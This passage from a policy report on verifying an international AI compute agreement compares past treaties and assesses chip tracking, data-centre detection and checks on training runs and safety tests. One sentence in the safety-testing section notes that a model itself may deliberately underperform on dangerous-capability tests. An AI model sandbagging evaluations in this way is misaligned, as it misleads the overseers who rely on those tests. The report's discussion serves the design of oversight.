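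Negotiators seem to fit penalties to the problem, which makes both distortions likely. Koremenos drew a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security to test how their detailed provisions deal with problems such as the temptation to cheat. Random sampling avoids the bias of studying only famous treaties, but it cannot remove the bias that arises because states chose the provisions.

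Scholars also disagree about how well states make these choices. *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms* contrasts two views. The enforcement school holds that states must choose between substantial treaties that members often break and shallow ones that they keep. Researchers who study the "rational design" of institutions think that states can avoid both outcomes by adjusting a treaty's terms. If so, treaties with strong penalties may do well partly because skilled negotiators wrote them, and an AI agreement that copied only the penalties might not do as well.

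Some governments may also want weak penalties because they expect to cheat occasionally. Downs explains the GATT's mild enforcement this way. Political leaders usually gained from free trade, but they knew they might want to protect an industry during a recession, and they could not predict when. They therefore preferred penalties high enough to discourage frequent violations but low enough to allow occasional ones. A government that is unsure whether it will want to resume AI training in a crisis has the same reason to resist automatic penalties. Its resistance would be evidence about its intentions, and adding the penalties over its objections might lead it to refuse to sign rather than improve its behaviour.

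### Experiments that assign the rules

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides which agreements have enforcement, so selection does not bias the comparison. In games designed to resemble environmental agreements, players decide whether to contribute to something that benefits everyone. They can avoid contributing by staying out of the agreement, or by joining and then breaking their promise. Penalties for breaking promises do not improve compliance if players can stay out without penalty, but they improve it significantly when the rules also penalise staying out.

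The earlier evidence therefore calls for caution, because experiments that force everyone to take part can make enforcement look more reliable than it would be among states. Under a compute cap, a coalition could penalise non-participants by denying them chips. The laboratory result suggests that a coalition needs such a measure as well as penalties for its own members, but the size of the effect is a poor guide to how governments would behave. Players in these games contribute modest sums and know the exact payoffs, while governments would be deciding about their security with only a rough idea of what superintelligence could do.

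### Scope is missing from the data

None of these studies measures how many kinds of conduct a treaty regulates. The protocol for the review by Hoffman and colleagues, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, lists "scope" among the attributes to analyse, but defines it as the number of countries that are party to an agreement. Downs and his co-authors scored depth and enforcement, and compared soft and strict agreements that also differed in membership. The studies therefore give evidence on whether penalties help, but only indirect evidence on whether a shorter list of obligations helps.

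To test the effect of scope directly, researchers would need to score many treaties separately for scope, membership, depth and enforcement, then compare broad and narrow treaties that matched on the other three. They would still have to account for selection bias, since negotiators may keep a treaty narrow because its subject is difficult.

The WTO agreements are broad and have probably increased trade, which is some evidence against the idea that broad agreements cannot work. But in trade, each injured country can retaliate and is often willing to. The data do not show whether a broad agreement could do as well in a field where countries lack that option.

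## What happened to broad and narrow treaties in arms control and the environment?

The statistical studies did not score treaties for scope, so evidence about scope has to come from particular treaties. Several pairs of treaties, and one pair of rules within a single treaty, deal with similar problems in different ways. Because most of the pairs also differ in date, membership and technology, they are more useful for seeing how a kind of obligation held up or failed than for measuring how much its scope contributed.

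### Nuclear tests

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit Soviet territory. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers came from political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, not from seismologists. Every visit would also have been an opportunity to spy.

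In July 1963, Khrushchev said that a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water was feasible because it would avoid the inspection problem, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. Negotiators in Moscow then agreed on the treaty in 12 days. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for the on-site inspections that worried the Kremlin, according to JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The Limited Test Ban Treaty had no inspectors and no list of penalties. Each party monitored the others with its own instruments and could withdraw on three months' notice.

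The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater, although debris from some underground explosions drifted across borders. France and China stayed out of the treaty and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Underground testing increased after the treaty, as EBSCO's *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty* notes, and the three powers continued to develop warheads.

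Whether moving the tests underground counts as success depends on the treaty's aim. The National Security Archive (2003) describes the treaty as addressing fallout, and the move did not defeat that purpose because a contained underground test releases little of it. But it ended any hope of slowing the arms race. A compute agreement that exempted whatever inspectors could not easily see, such as small or scattered sites, would similarly encourage developers to move training there. The move would bring no comparable benefit, because training a dangerous model across thirty modest data centres does not make it safer.

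The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion. It provides for a worldwide network of sensors and for on-site inspections, but its 179 parties cannot carry out inspections until the treaty enters into force. That requires ratification by 44 named countries, and nine of those ratifications are missing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

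Even so, states have carried out fewer than 12 tests in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea have announced tests since the treaty opened for signature. A complete ban without legal force has thus coincided with far less testing than the partial ban, which has been in force since 1963.

The treaty is only partly responsible for the decline in nuclear testing. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992, before negotiators had finished the text, and the end of the Cold War had made new warheads less urgent. The United States also gains from restraint by others. The experts consulted in *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) agreed that if it resumed full tests, other countries would follow and catch up in nuclear knowledge. In the terms of Gan's game, Washington then gains less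 from breaking out alone than from mutual restraint, so the ban can hold with little punishment.

The nuclear test ban depends on countries' confidence that others are complying, and that confidence has weakened. In late 2025, President Trump accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny, and threatened to resume American tests. American and Chinese officials met quietly during 2026 to discuss the allegations, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). On-site inspections might settle the dispute, but that part of the treaty has never started.

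Better sensors might not have ended the disagreement over inspection. Daley describes a long argument about whether a cheat could muffle an underground nuclear test by setting it off in a large cavity. The technique was real, but whether it was practical depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces a cheat would leave. Opponents of a complete test ban chose the assumptions that favoured the cheat, while supporters stressed how hard the trick would be. Opponents of a compute cap could make the same kind of argument about hidden clusters, because almost no inspection system can rule out every way of cheating.

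### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 each ban a whole category of weapon, but their enforcement differs.

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Obligations | Do not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins without a peaceful purpose; destroy existing stocks | Do not develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons; destroy existing weapons and the plants that made them |
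| Checks | Consultation between parties, or a complaint to the UN Security Council | Declarations, routine inspections of military and industrial sites, and "challenge" inspections that any party can request |
| Consequences | Whatever the Security Council decides, subject to a veto | Suspension of rights, collective measures, or referral to the UN |

Within a few years of signing the ban on biological weapons, the Soviet Union was hiding a weapons programme inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The American government suspected a weapons accident and the Soviet government blamed tainted meat, but nobody had the right to send an inspector. Western governments learned the size of the programme mainly from defectors, and the Russian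 president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it only in 1992.

Detecting violations would have had little effect because the treaty offered almost no way to respond to them. A complaint would have gone to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action. Former members of the programme have said they assumed the Americans were cheating too. If their leaders believed the same, the treaty failed partly because it gave neither side any way to reassure the other.

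Compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention would have been difficult to inspect. Daley cites Vaynman and Volpe's example of a fermenter that can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, in a building full of unrelated commercial secrets. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection protocol before the talks collapsed in 2001. Daley attributes the failure to disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls, which the technology made harder to settle. Limiting the convention to a single germ would not have solved this, since inspectors would still have had to examine the same fermenters.

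The Chemical Weapons Convention combined a total ban with intrusive inspection. An army needs tonnes of chemical agent, so a serious programme requires plants and storage that inspectors can count. A biological arsenal is harder to inspect because it can be regrown from a small culture. The inspected party may cover equipment unrelated to the treaty, which limits the loss of secrets. Members may not trade certain chemicals with countries outside the convention, so chemical companies had a commercial reason to want their governments to join. By July 2023, members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, although the United States finished 11 years after the final deadline.

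The treaty's timing probably helped as much as its design. Negotiators finished the text after the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow had already agreed to scrap most of their chemical weapons. Both governments may have accepted inspectors because they no longer wanted the weapons.

The convention has also had serious violations. Syria joined in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus had brought it close to an American military strike. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries removed and helped to destroy. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the inspections, later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine after Syria joined. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, four years after the first of the attacks the investigators examined. Russia vetoed a Security Council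 resolution to extend an earlier joint inquiry that had blamed Syria.

Britain holds Russia responsible for the nerve agent that poisoned a former spy in Salisbury in March 2018, about five months after Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, the treaty's strongest tool. The inspectors were good at accounting for the weapons governments declared, but much less able to penalize a government for keeping some back, especially when a permanent member of the Security Council protected it.

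How much of this applies to AI depends on where a training cap falls between missile silos and biotechnology. Daley places large clusters between the two, because they are easy to see but one cluster can serve commercial products, permitted research and military programmes. A total ban on chemical weapons also makes a breach easy to prove, since finding one undeclared shell is enough. Inspectors who found a large undeclared cluster would still have to show what it had been computing, unless the agreement made the failure to declare it a breach in itself.

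### Tanker equipment and oil discharges

The rules on oil pollution from ships allow the clearest comparison, because the same countries accepted two kinds of obligation over the same years. After delivering its cargo, a tanker used to fill some of its empty tanks with sea water as ballast and wash out the others. The water mixed with oil left on the tank walls, and captains pumped the mixture overboard before reaching port. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, estimates that the leftover oil was about 0.4 per cent of the cargo. That is roughly 400 tonnes for an average tanker, and a million tonnes or more a year for the world's fleet.

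MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, has rules limiting what a captain may discharge and separate rules prescribing what equipment a tanker must carry.

| | Discharge limits | Equipment rules |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | No visible oil within 50 miles of the coast; at most 60 litres a mile elsewhere; at most 1/15,000 of cargo capacity per voyage | Separate ballast tanks, a system that washes tanks with crude oil instead of sea water, or both, depending on the ship's age |
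| Checks | Patrols by aircraft and ships; inspectors in oil-exporting ports look for suspiciously clean tanks | Inspection during construction and in any port |
| Consequences | Prosecution, often only by the country where the ship has its registration | Prosecution, or detention of the ship in port |
| Cost to the owner | Careful procedures could save $17,000 a voyage in oil | $5 million a ship for separate ballast tanks, plus $1,500 a voyage |

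The limit of 1/15,000 allows the average tanker to discharge about 7 tonnes of oil instead of 400, so full compliance would have nearly ended the pollution. Oil companies preferred the discharge limits because they were cheaper, and most shipping countries objected to the equipment rules as a needless expense. Anyone forecasting from cost or the industry's wishes would have favoured the discharge limits.

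*Regime design matters* (Mitchell 1994) found that rules requiring equipment on oil tankers produced "dramatically higher levels of compliance" than limits on oil discharges. Both sets of rules gave owners strong economic reasons to cheat and applied to the same countries at the same time, so Mitchell attributes the difference to how the rules worked. An owner installed the equipment once, in a shipyard, and any port could check that it was there. A captain could break a discharge limit on every voyage, far from witnesses, and a patrol that spotted an oil slick still had to connect it with a ship. Detaining a ship that lacked the equipment also cost its owner money immediately, without waiting for a court in the country of registration.

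The apparent saving of $17,000 a voyage does not contradict this, because the person who did the extra work often gained little from it. Oil companies liked the limit of 1/15,000 because it forced independent tanker owners to save oil that belonged to the companies. Separate ballast tanks took the decision away from the captain, since clean ballast water leaves little to dump. Mitchell argues that the equipment rules mostly prevented violations instead of deterring them.

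Giles (2022) argues in *Next Generation Compliance* that the structure of an American environmental rule explains compliance better than later enforcement does, since a company that obeys one rule may ignore another. In the Acid Rain Program, which limited sulphur emissions from power stations, instruments measured emissions continuously and a utility paid an automatic penalty if it exceeded its allowance. When an instrument failed, the utility had to report emissions that were probably higher than the true figure, so it had a reason to keep the instrument working. Reported compliance was over 99 per cent with very little enforcement.

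A compute agreement could copy the missing-data rule. If the records of a 10,000-chip cluster had a ten-day gap, inspectors could assume the chips had spent all ten days on a single training run. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, that would count as 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 9 per cent of a 10²⁶ cap. However, a similar programme in California did worse. Its sites differed too much for one method of calculation, its instruments broke down, and it had no automatic penalties, so officials had to audit every site every year. In both programmes, a government also had authority over the companies, whereas no government would have authority over great powers in a treaty.

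A limit on training runs resembles a discharge limit, because a run happens out of sight, ends within months, and only its operator knows for certain what took place. Rules on chips resemble the equipment rules, because chips are durable, only a handful of factories make them, and inspectors can count them. Governments could require manufacturers to register every advanced chip before sale, much as surveyors check a tanker in the shipyard. Mitchell's result suggests that states would comply better with a registration rule than with a promise not to exceed a certain number of FLOP, even if they liked the registration rule less.

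The comparison is imperfect because a registered chip can still be used in a forbidden run, while a separate ballast tank eliminates most of the oily water. Only hardware that blocked its own use in large runs would be a close equivalent. Tankers also have to visit foreign ports, where other governments can inspect and detain them, but a data centre stays where it is built. The nearest thing to a port visit is the sale of the chip, and a country that makes its own chips can avoid even that.

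Required equipment does not stop a determined cheat either. In 2022, a ship management company and the chief engineer of a bulk carrier pleaded guilty over false records of oily water that had bypassed the ship's separator, according to Blank Rome's *Oily Water Pollution Prosecutions Continue*. Oil pollution falls when most ships comply, so the treaty can still work despite a few such cases, but a single violation might defeat a cap on AI training.

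The scope of the oil pollution regime also grew as enforcement improved. Mitchell (1993) writes in *Intentional Oil Pollution* that after leadership passed from Britain to the United States, the institution had "significantly wider scope" and stronger ways of making decisions. The shipping countries accepted the equipment rules largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more. Good design explains why owners complied, but the rules existed because a powerful government demanded them. An AI agreement would need the two leading powers to demand such rules of themselves.

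### Ozone and climate

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 began as a narrow agreement about eight chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It followed the Vienna Convention of 1985, a framework agreement that provided for research and cooperation but set no limits on the chemicals. The protocol required industrialised members to halve their use of CFCs, gases found in refrigerators and spray cans, within about a decade.

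Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on a listed chemical by consensus or, if that fails, by a qualified two-thirds vote. The new limit then binds every member without further ratification. Adding a chemical to the list takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Governments used these two procedures to go from halving CFCs to ending almost all production, and from controlling eight chemicals to controlling nearly a hundred. Negotiators could therefore start with what they could agree on in 1987 and strengthen the treaty as substitutes improved.

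Under the protocol, governments report their own production and trade, and no international inspectors visit the factories. Its strength is that members restrict trade in the listed chemicals with countries outside the treaty. This fits the finding by Hoffman and colleagues that penalties are associated with better results and oversight is not.

In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett explains that outsiders believed the threat of trade restrictions because members had their own reasons to carry it out. If members cut production and kept trading freely, factories would move to non-members and the chemicals would return as imports. Ordinary sanctions, by contrast, mostly hurt the countries that impose them. When Russia threatened not to comply in the 1990s, the other members threatened, more by implication than openly, to restrict its trade, and Barrett reports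 that this worked.

Rich members also covered the costs that poorer ones incurred by complying, and Barrett thinks the threat of sanctions would have seemed unfair without these payments. In his account, the payments meant that rich countries had to persuade one another less to cut their own emissions than to keep paying for other countries' cuts. An AI coalition that offered poorer countries access to its chips would likewise have to persuade its members every year to keep providing it.

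Two circumstances made the Montreal Protocol easier than an AI limit would be. Chemical companies were developing substitutes they could sell, and Downs and colleagues noted that much of the reduction came before ratification, which suggests that the early limits were not very deep. Scientists can also detect banned gases in air samples, a check that governments cannot falsify, whereas a secret training run leaves no comparable trace in the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

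The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, like the Montreal Protocol, followed a framework convention (the UN climate convention of 1992), so starting with a framework cannot explain why Montreal did better. Kyoto set binding limits meant to bring industrialised countries' combined emissions to about 5 per cent below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. The limits covered six greenhouse gases from almost every part of the economy but did not apply to developing countries.

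Kyoto's checks were more thorough than Montreal's, since teams of experts reviewed each country's emission figures, but its penalty was much weaker. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus 30 per cent in the next period, and it could avoid this by leaving the protocol. Barrett, who wrote before the protocol took effect, thought its negotiators had focused on targets and timetables and neglected participation and enforcement. He warned that the agreement might never enter into force, or might not last if it did.

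The Kyoto Protocol entered into force in 2005 without the United States, which signed but never ratified it. Canada was far above its target when it announced its withdrawal in 2011, and Japan and Russia declined new targets for the second commitment period. World emissions rose even though the countries that stayed met their limits for 2008 to 2012, some by buying credits and others because their industry had shrunk after the fall of communism.

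The breadth of the climate problem weakened enforcement by making trade restrictions, the natural punishment, impractical. Montreal's trade measures would have been difficult to copy because nearly every product causes some greenhouse gas emissions, and Barrett considered it virtually impossible to work out the emissions behind each traded good. The European Union has since begun charging for the emissions behind imports of a few materials, including steel and cement, so border measures are feasible when they cover few products.

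Advanced chips are more like CFCs than carbon dioxide, because few companies make them and customs officers can identify them. Products made with AI are more like goods whose manufacture emitted carbon, since nobody can easily tell whether a forbidden model helped to design an imported car. A coalition could therefore imitate the Montreal Protocol by restricting chips and the machines that make them, but not by restricting every product made with AI. It would also lack an equivalent of the substitutes that replaced CFCs, because no cheaper product offers governments what they hope to get from superintelligence.

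### A narrow treaty that expired

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, had the features that advocates of narrow agreements usually want. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads (those on long-range missiles and bombers) and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. The parties extended the treaty for five years in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026.

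The pandemic halted New START inspections in 2020, long before the treaty ended. The war in Ukraine prevented their return, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. Both governments then had to rely on their own intelligence. According to CISAC's *Responding to Putin's Proposal to Extend New START*, the American government assessed in January 2025 that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit during 2024. Regular inspections might have settled whether it had, but neither side could make the other readmit its inspectors.

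New START's narrow scope had made inspection practical, but it also became a reason to let the treaty expire. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) quotes the American under secretary for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, who calls Russia's larger number of tactical (shorter-range) nuclear weapons an "intolerable disadvantage" and faults New START for leaving them out. He also wanted any new agreement to address China's growing arsenal. American opponents of the treaty argued that its limits kept the United States from deploying enough weapons to deter both Russia and China, according to Cyprus Mail's *Trump rejects Putin offer of one year extension of New START* (2026). In terms of Gan's game, mutual restraint had become less valuable to Washington, and inspectors cannot restore that value by making cheating riskier.

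President Putin had offered to keep to the central limits informally for another year, but President Trump rejected the offer in favour of negotiating a new treaty. Russia's foreign minister said in February that Russia would still respect the limits as long as the United States did. This restraint may last for some time, because Russia could add warheads faster than the United States if the limits collapsed, according to Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START. The restraint now depends on each side's own intelligence and on its fear of the other's response.

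No comparable treaty has replaced it. In November 2026, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks that would include China, as Washington had wanted. According to the Arms Control Association, their joint statement contained no steps towards limits on arsenals. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said it would not force any country to comply.

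## Which AI obligations can be checked, and at what scale?

New START let inspectors count missiles, bombers and warheads at declared bases. Inspectors could count chips and data centres in much the same way, but an AI agreement might also limit computations, research or military decisions, which leave much less to count. To check those limits, inspectors would depend on records and equipment inside the inspected state, and sometimes on that state's own statements.

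### What inspectors would have to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, studied rules on AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. They drew on published research and 18 interviews with specialists, and concluded that inspectors would have to establish four things:

- Declared work took place as the operator described it.
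- The declared work obeys the rules.
- Known data centres did no other large piece of work.
- Nobody has a large, undeclared collection of chips.

A government that wanted to cheat would do it where inspectors were least likely to notice, so the system is only about as good as its weakest check. In an invented example, the chance of detection is 80 per cent for a false declaration, 60 per cent for undeclared work in a known data centre and 20 per cent for a hidden data centre. The government would hide a data centre, and 20 per cent is less than the 32 per cent needed for deterrence in Gan's example. Spending more on the other checks would not make a hidden data centre easier to detect.

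Some rules can be checked with only part of this system. To enforce a limit on how many chips a state may own, inspectors need only the last check, because it doesn't matter how the chips are used. To enforce a duty to do particular work, they need only confirm that the work was done. A ban on certain kinds of training is much harder to check, because inspectors also have to show that no such training happened anywhere else.

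### Six sources of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four checks.

| Layer | Evidence it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Present chips are probably not secure against a determined state |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
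| Sensors on or near chips | Power use, temperature and similar readings | Readings give only a rough idea of the work done |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Success depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Admissions and inconsistent answers | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages, hacking | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

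The chip layer relies on two existing features. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, and confidential computing lets two parties feed secret data into a program that both have examined. Together they could let a chip sign a record of the model, code and data it used without revealing them. But researchers keep finding flaws in such features, including 55 in Intel's and AMD's versions in 2024. Replacing insecure chips would also be expensive, since four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

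Taps and sensors avoid some of these problems because they sit outside the chip. Both governments could examine their design and attach them to existing machines. Precise monitoring might take one device per chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

The three layers that depend on people need no new technology. Developers publicly credited 287 contributors for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini, any of whom might have reported a violation. The number of potential witnesses could shrink as AI takes over more of the work, and a secret project would also employ fewer and more carefully chosen people.

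Combining layers helps if they fail for different reasons. Three independent layers that each had a 20 per cent chance of exposing a hidden data centre would together have a 49 per cent chance. Real layers are not fully independent, because a small project is both harder for satellites to see and less likely to be known to a whistleblower.

### Counting chips

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to check. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, and Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors track each chip from the factory to the data centre where it will be used. Inspectors would need access to the factories, where they would use production records, cameras and interviews to confirm that no chips left unrecorded. Owners would register the identity and location of their chips and report every sale. Inspectors would then visit declared data centres and check that a random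 sample of the registered chips is there. Scher and Thiergart estimate that registration and counting could begin within a year, given the political will.

Remote checks could replace many of these visits. A server would send a signal to a chip and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres. The chip has to use a secret key stored inside it to prove that it sent the reply. H100 chips have such a key, but it is unclear whether a government could extract it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the method would take two to four years to prepare.

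Registering the millions of chips already in use would be harder. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of these chips, so a new registry would start with owners' declarations, supplemented by sales records and intelligence.

### Finding data centres

Inspectors can easily confirm that a declared data centre exists and holds the chips its owner listed, but it is much harder to confirm that a government has declared all its data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of any compute limit into three problems: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. For each, they look for an "enforcement breaking point", the compute threshold at which a measure stops being effective.

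They expect that the first two problems can still be solved at low thresholds. Inspectors can monitor each known chip individually, and if doubts remain, the operator can cut the power to the whole site. New chips still have to come from the few plants able to make them. The search for undeclared chips fails first, because a smaller site looks more like an ordinary building and there are more buildings to confuse it with. Worldwide, there may be 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts (MW), but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

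Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how many chips could be hidden using data from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China, and the other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That is a rough ceiling on the size of the largest hidden cluster, because one government would have to have collected all the missing chips to reach it.

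Knowing who owns a chip is not enough to locate it. Epoch AI identified the sites of only 15 per cent of the chips, although it limited its search to large sites and public sources.

Analysts can recognise a data centre in satellite images mainly by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and needs cooling towers or large chillers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Such a small building with so much cooling stands out, because only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the sort of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

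Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that when nobody is trying to hide a site, detection mostly works down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents and degrades sharply below that. They cannot rule out that a government could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest of these would be difficult to conceal.

The 10,000 figure relies on one small study, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program that identifies data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four cases are too few to establish the smallest size the program can detect, and Koopmanschap and Barten accept that greater effort, or the methods of intelligence agencies, might find smaller sites. A national search would also depend on the false alarm rate. If a program wrongly flagged 1 per cent of 100,000 large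 buildings, inspectors would have to check 1,000 false leads.

The size of site that inspectors must be able to find depends on the training cap. The next table assumes chips that perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run of 10⁷ seconds, a little under four months.

| Cap on one training run | Chips that would reach it | Power | Chance of finding an undeclared site from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
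| 10²⁴ FLOP | 100 | 0.1 MW | Very poor, with no distinctive outward sign |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,000 | 1 MW | Poor, because the site resembles ordinary commercial buildings |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10,000 | 10 MW | Good, unless the government is hiding the site |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 100,000 | 100 MW | Good, with some doubt if the government is hiding the site |

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare cap training compute. Two set the cap at 10²⁷ FLOP, one at 10²⁵, and MIRI's draft at 10²⁴. MIRI's draft would also require monitoring of clusters of more than about 16 H100s. Satellites could help verify the highest of these caps but not MIRI's. Checking that one would depend on chip records and human sources. Caps may also have to fall over time, as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a dangerous system.

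Developers could evade even a high cap by splitting a training run across several smaller sites, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart would track chips instead of searching for buildings. They calculate that 5,000 H100s use about as much power as 5,500 American homes, too little to stand out. They also cite an estimate that over 80 per cent of data-centre power went to work other than AI, so searching buildings would intrude on many that the agreement does not cover. If chip tracking works, few new chips can go missing, so inspectors will need to look for hidden stocks mainly at the start.

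### Checking the size of a training run

Inspectors who know where the chips are still have to learn what the chips did. They could read the operator's code, which takes no new technology, but a country's code and models may be among its most closely guarded secrets. Scher and Thiergart, and Baker and colleagues, describe a way to check a declared run without handing these over:

1. During training, the operator regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's internal values at that moment. It also saves the data, code and settings used between checkpoints.
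2. The operator gives inspectors a hash of each item. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file but does not reveal the contents.
3. Inspectors choose some stretches of the training at random. In a data centre that both sides trust, computers start from one checkpoint, repeat the recorded steps and compare the result with the next checkpoint.
4. Only the verdict leaves the building. The inspected state guards the exits and limits how much data can leave, while the inspectors supply and operate the machines.

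Repeating a random sample of the training can expose a false record with little computing. Suppose a record covers 2,000 stretches of training and 5 per cent of them are false. Repeating 50 stretches chosen at random takes 2.5 per cent of the original computing and has about a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of including at least one false stretch.

The main thing missing is a trusted data centre, since each government would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the chips inside. Researchers also need reliable tests for forged records. Scher and Thiergart allow one to five years for the whole method. A smaller difficulty is that chips can round numbers differently when they repeat a calculation, so an honest record might not match exactly. Baker and colleagues list ways to remove this variation when running a finished model, such as using whole-number arithmetic.

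Inspectors must also be able to check the record against the real cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that inspectors hash and timestamp all data entering or leaving a data centre, so that the operator can later show that its declared work matches the traffic. The method works only for data centres that inspectors already know about.

A genuine record of one run does not prove that the cluster did nothing else. To check for other runs, inspectors would subtract the work they had verified from what the chips could have done, and see whether the remainder was large enough for a forbidden run. This is called compute accounting, and it has to be more precise for bigger clusters. Ten thousand chips running at full speed for a year perform about 3.15 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so under a cap of 10²⁶ the operator would have to account for 68 per cent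 of their capacity. With 100,000 chips it would have to account for 97 per cent, and a 5 per cent measurement error could hide a forbidden run. Honest declarations can also understate the compute used, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A run declared as 10²⁵ FLOP might have used 1.5 × 10²⁵.

Limits on the connections between chips would avoid much of this accounting. Inspectors could require chips to work in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections within each group and slow ones between groups. A group could still run a chatbot, but the groups could not exchange data quickly enough to train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think that governments could introduce these limits within a year, using modified network equipment, cameras and inspections, without access to code. The limits would hamper permitted work with images and video, and could stop working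 if developers learn to train over slower connections.

Other methods would identify training from measurements such as power use and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites programs that did this with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them on operators trying to mislead them. Counters inside chips could measure FLOP directly, but secure versions would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. The paper rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature.

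Harack and colleagues were more hopeful in 2025. They judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. Spending does not suggest that this effort has begun. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million of grants in 2024 for one leading approach, tamper-resistant monitoring devices attached to AI chips, and a further $2 million to $10 million expected for hardware mechanisms generally.

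### Checking safety tests

An agreement might require developers to test each new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Inspectors would have to confirm that the developer tested the same model that it released, and that nobody altered the test or stole the model. Confidential computing could do both by running the model and the test inside a protected part of the chip. The chip would produce a signed hash of the model, which inspectors would compare with a hash of the released version. The UK's AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a trial of safety tests with the AI developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

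Scher and Thiergart estimate that a way to prove that a released model is the same one that was tested is one to four years away. They doubt that present chips could protect this method against the most capable governments. Developers often change a model between testing and release, so inspectors would also need a secure record of each change or a rule requiring new tests after a change.

A genuine test can still give the wrong result. Testers may not find everything a model can do, and the developer or the model itself may deliberately lower the model's performance. Some dangers also appear only in real-world use. Inspectors could therefore enforce a duty to run a specified test much sooner than a duty to release only safe models.

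### Limits on running models

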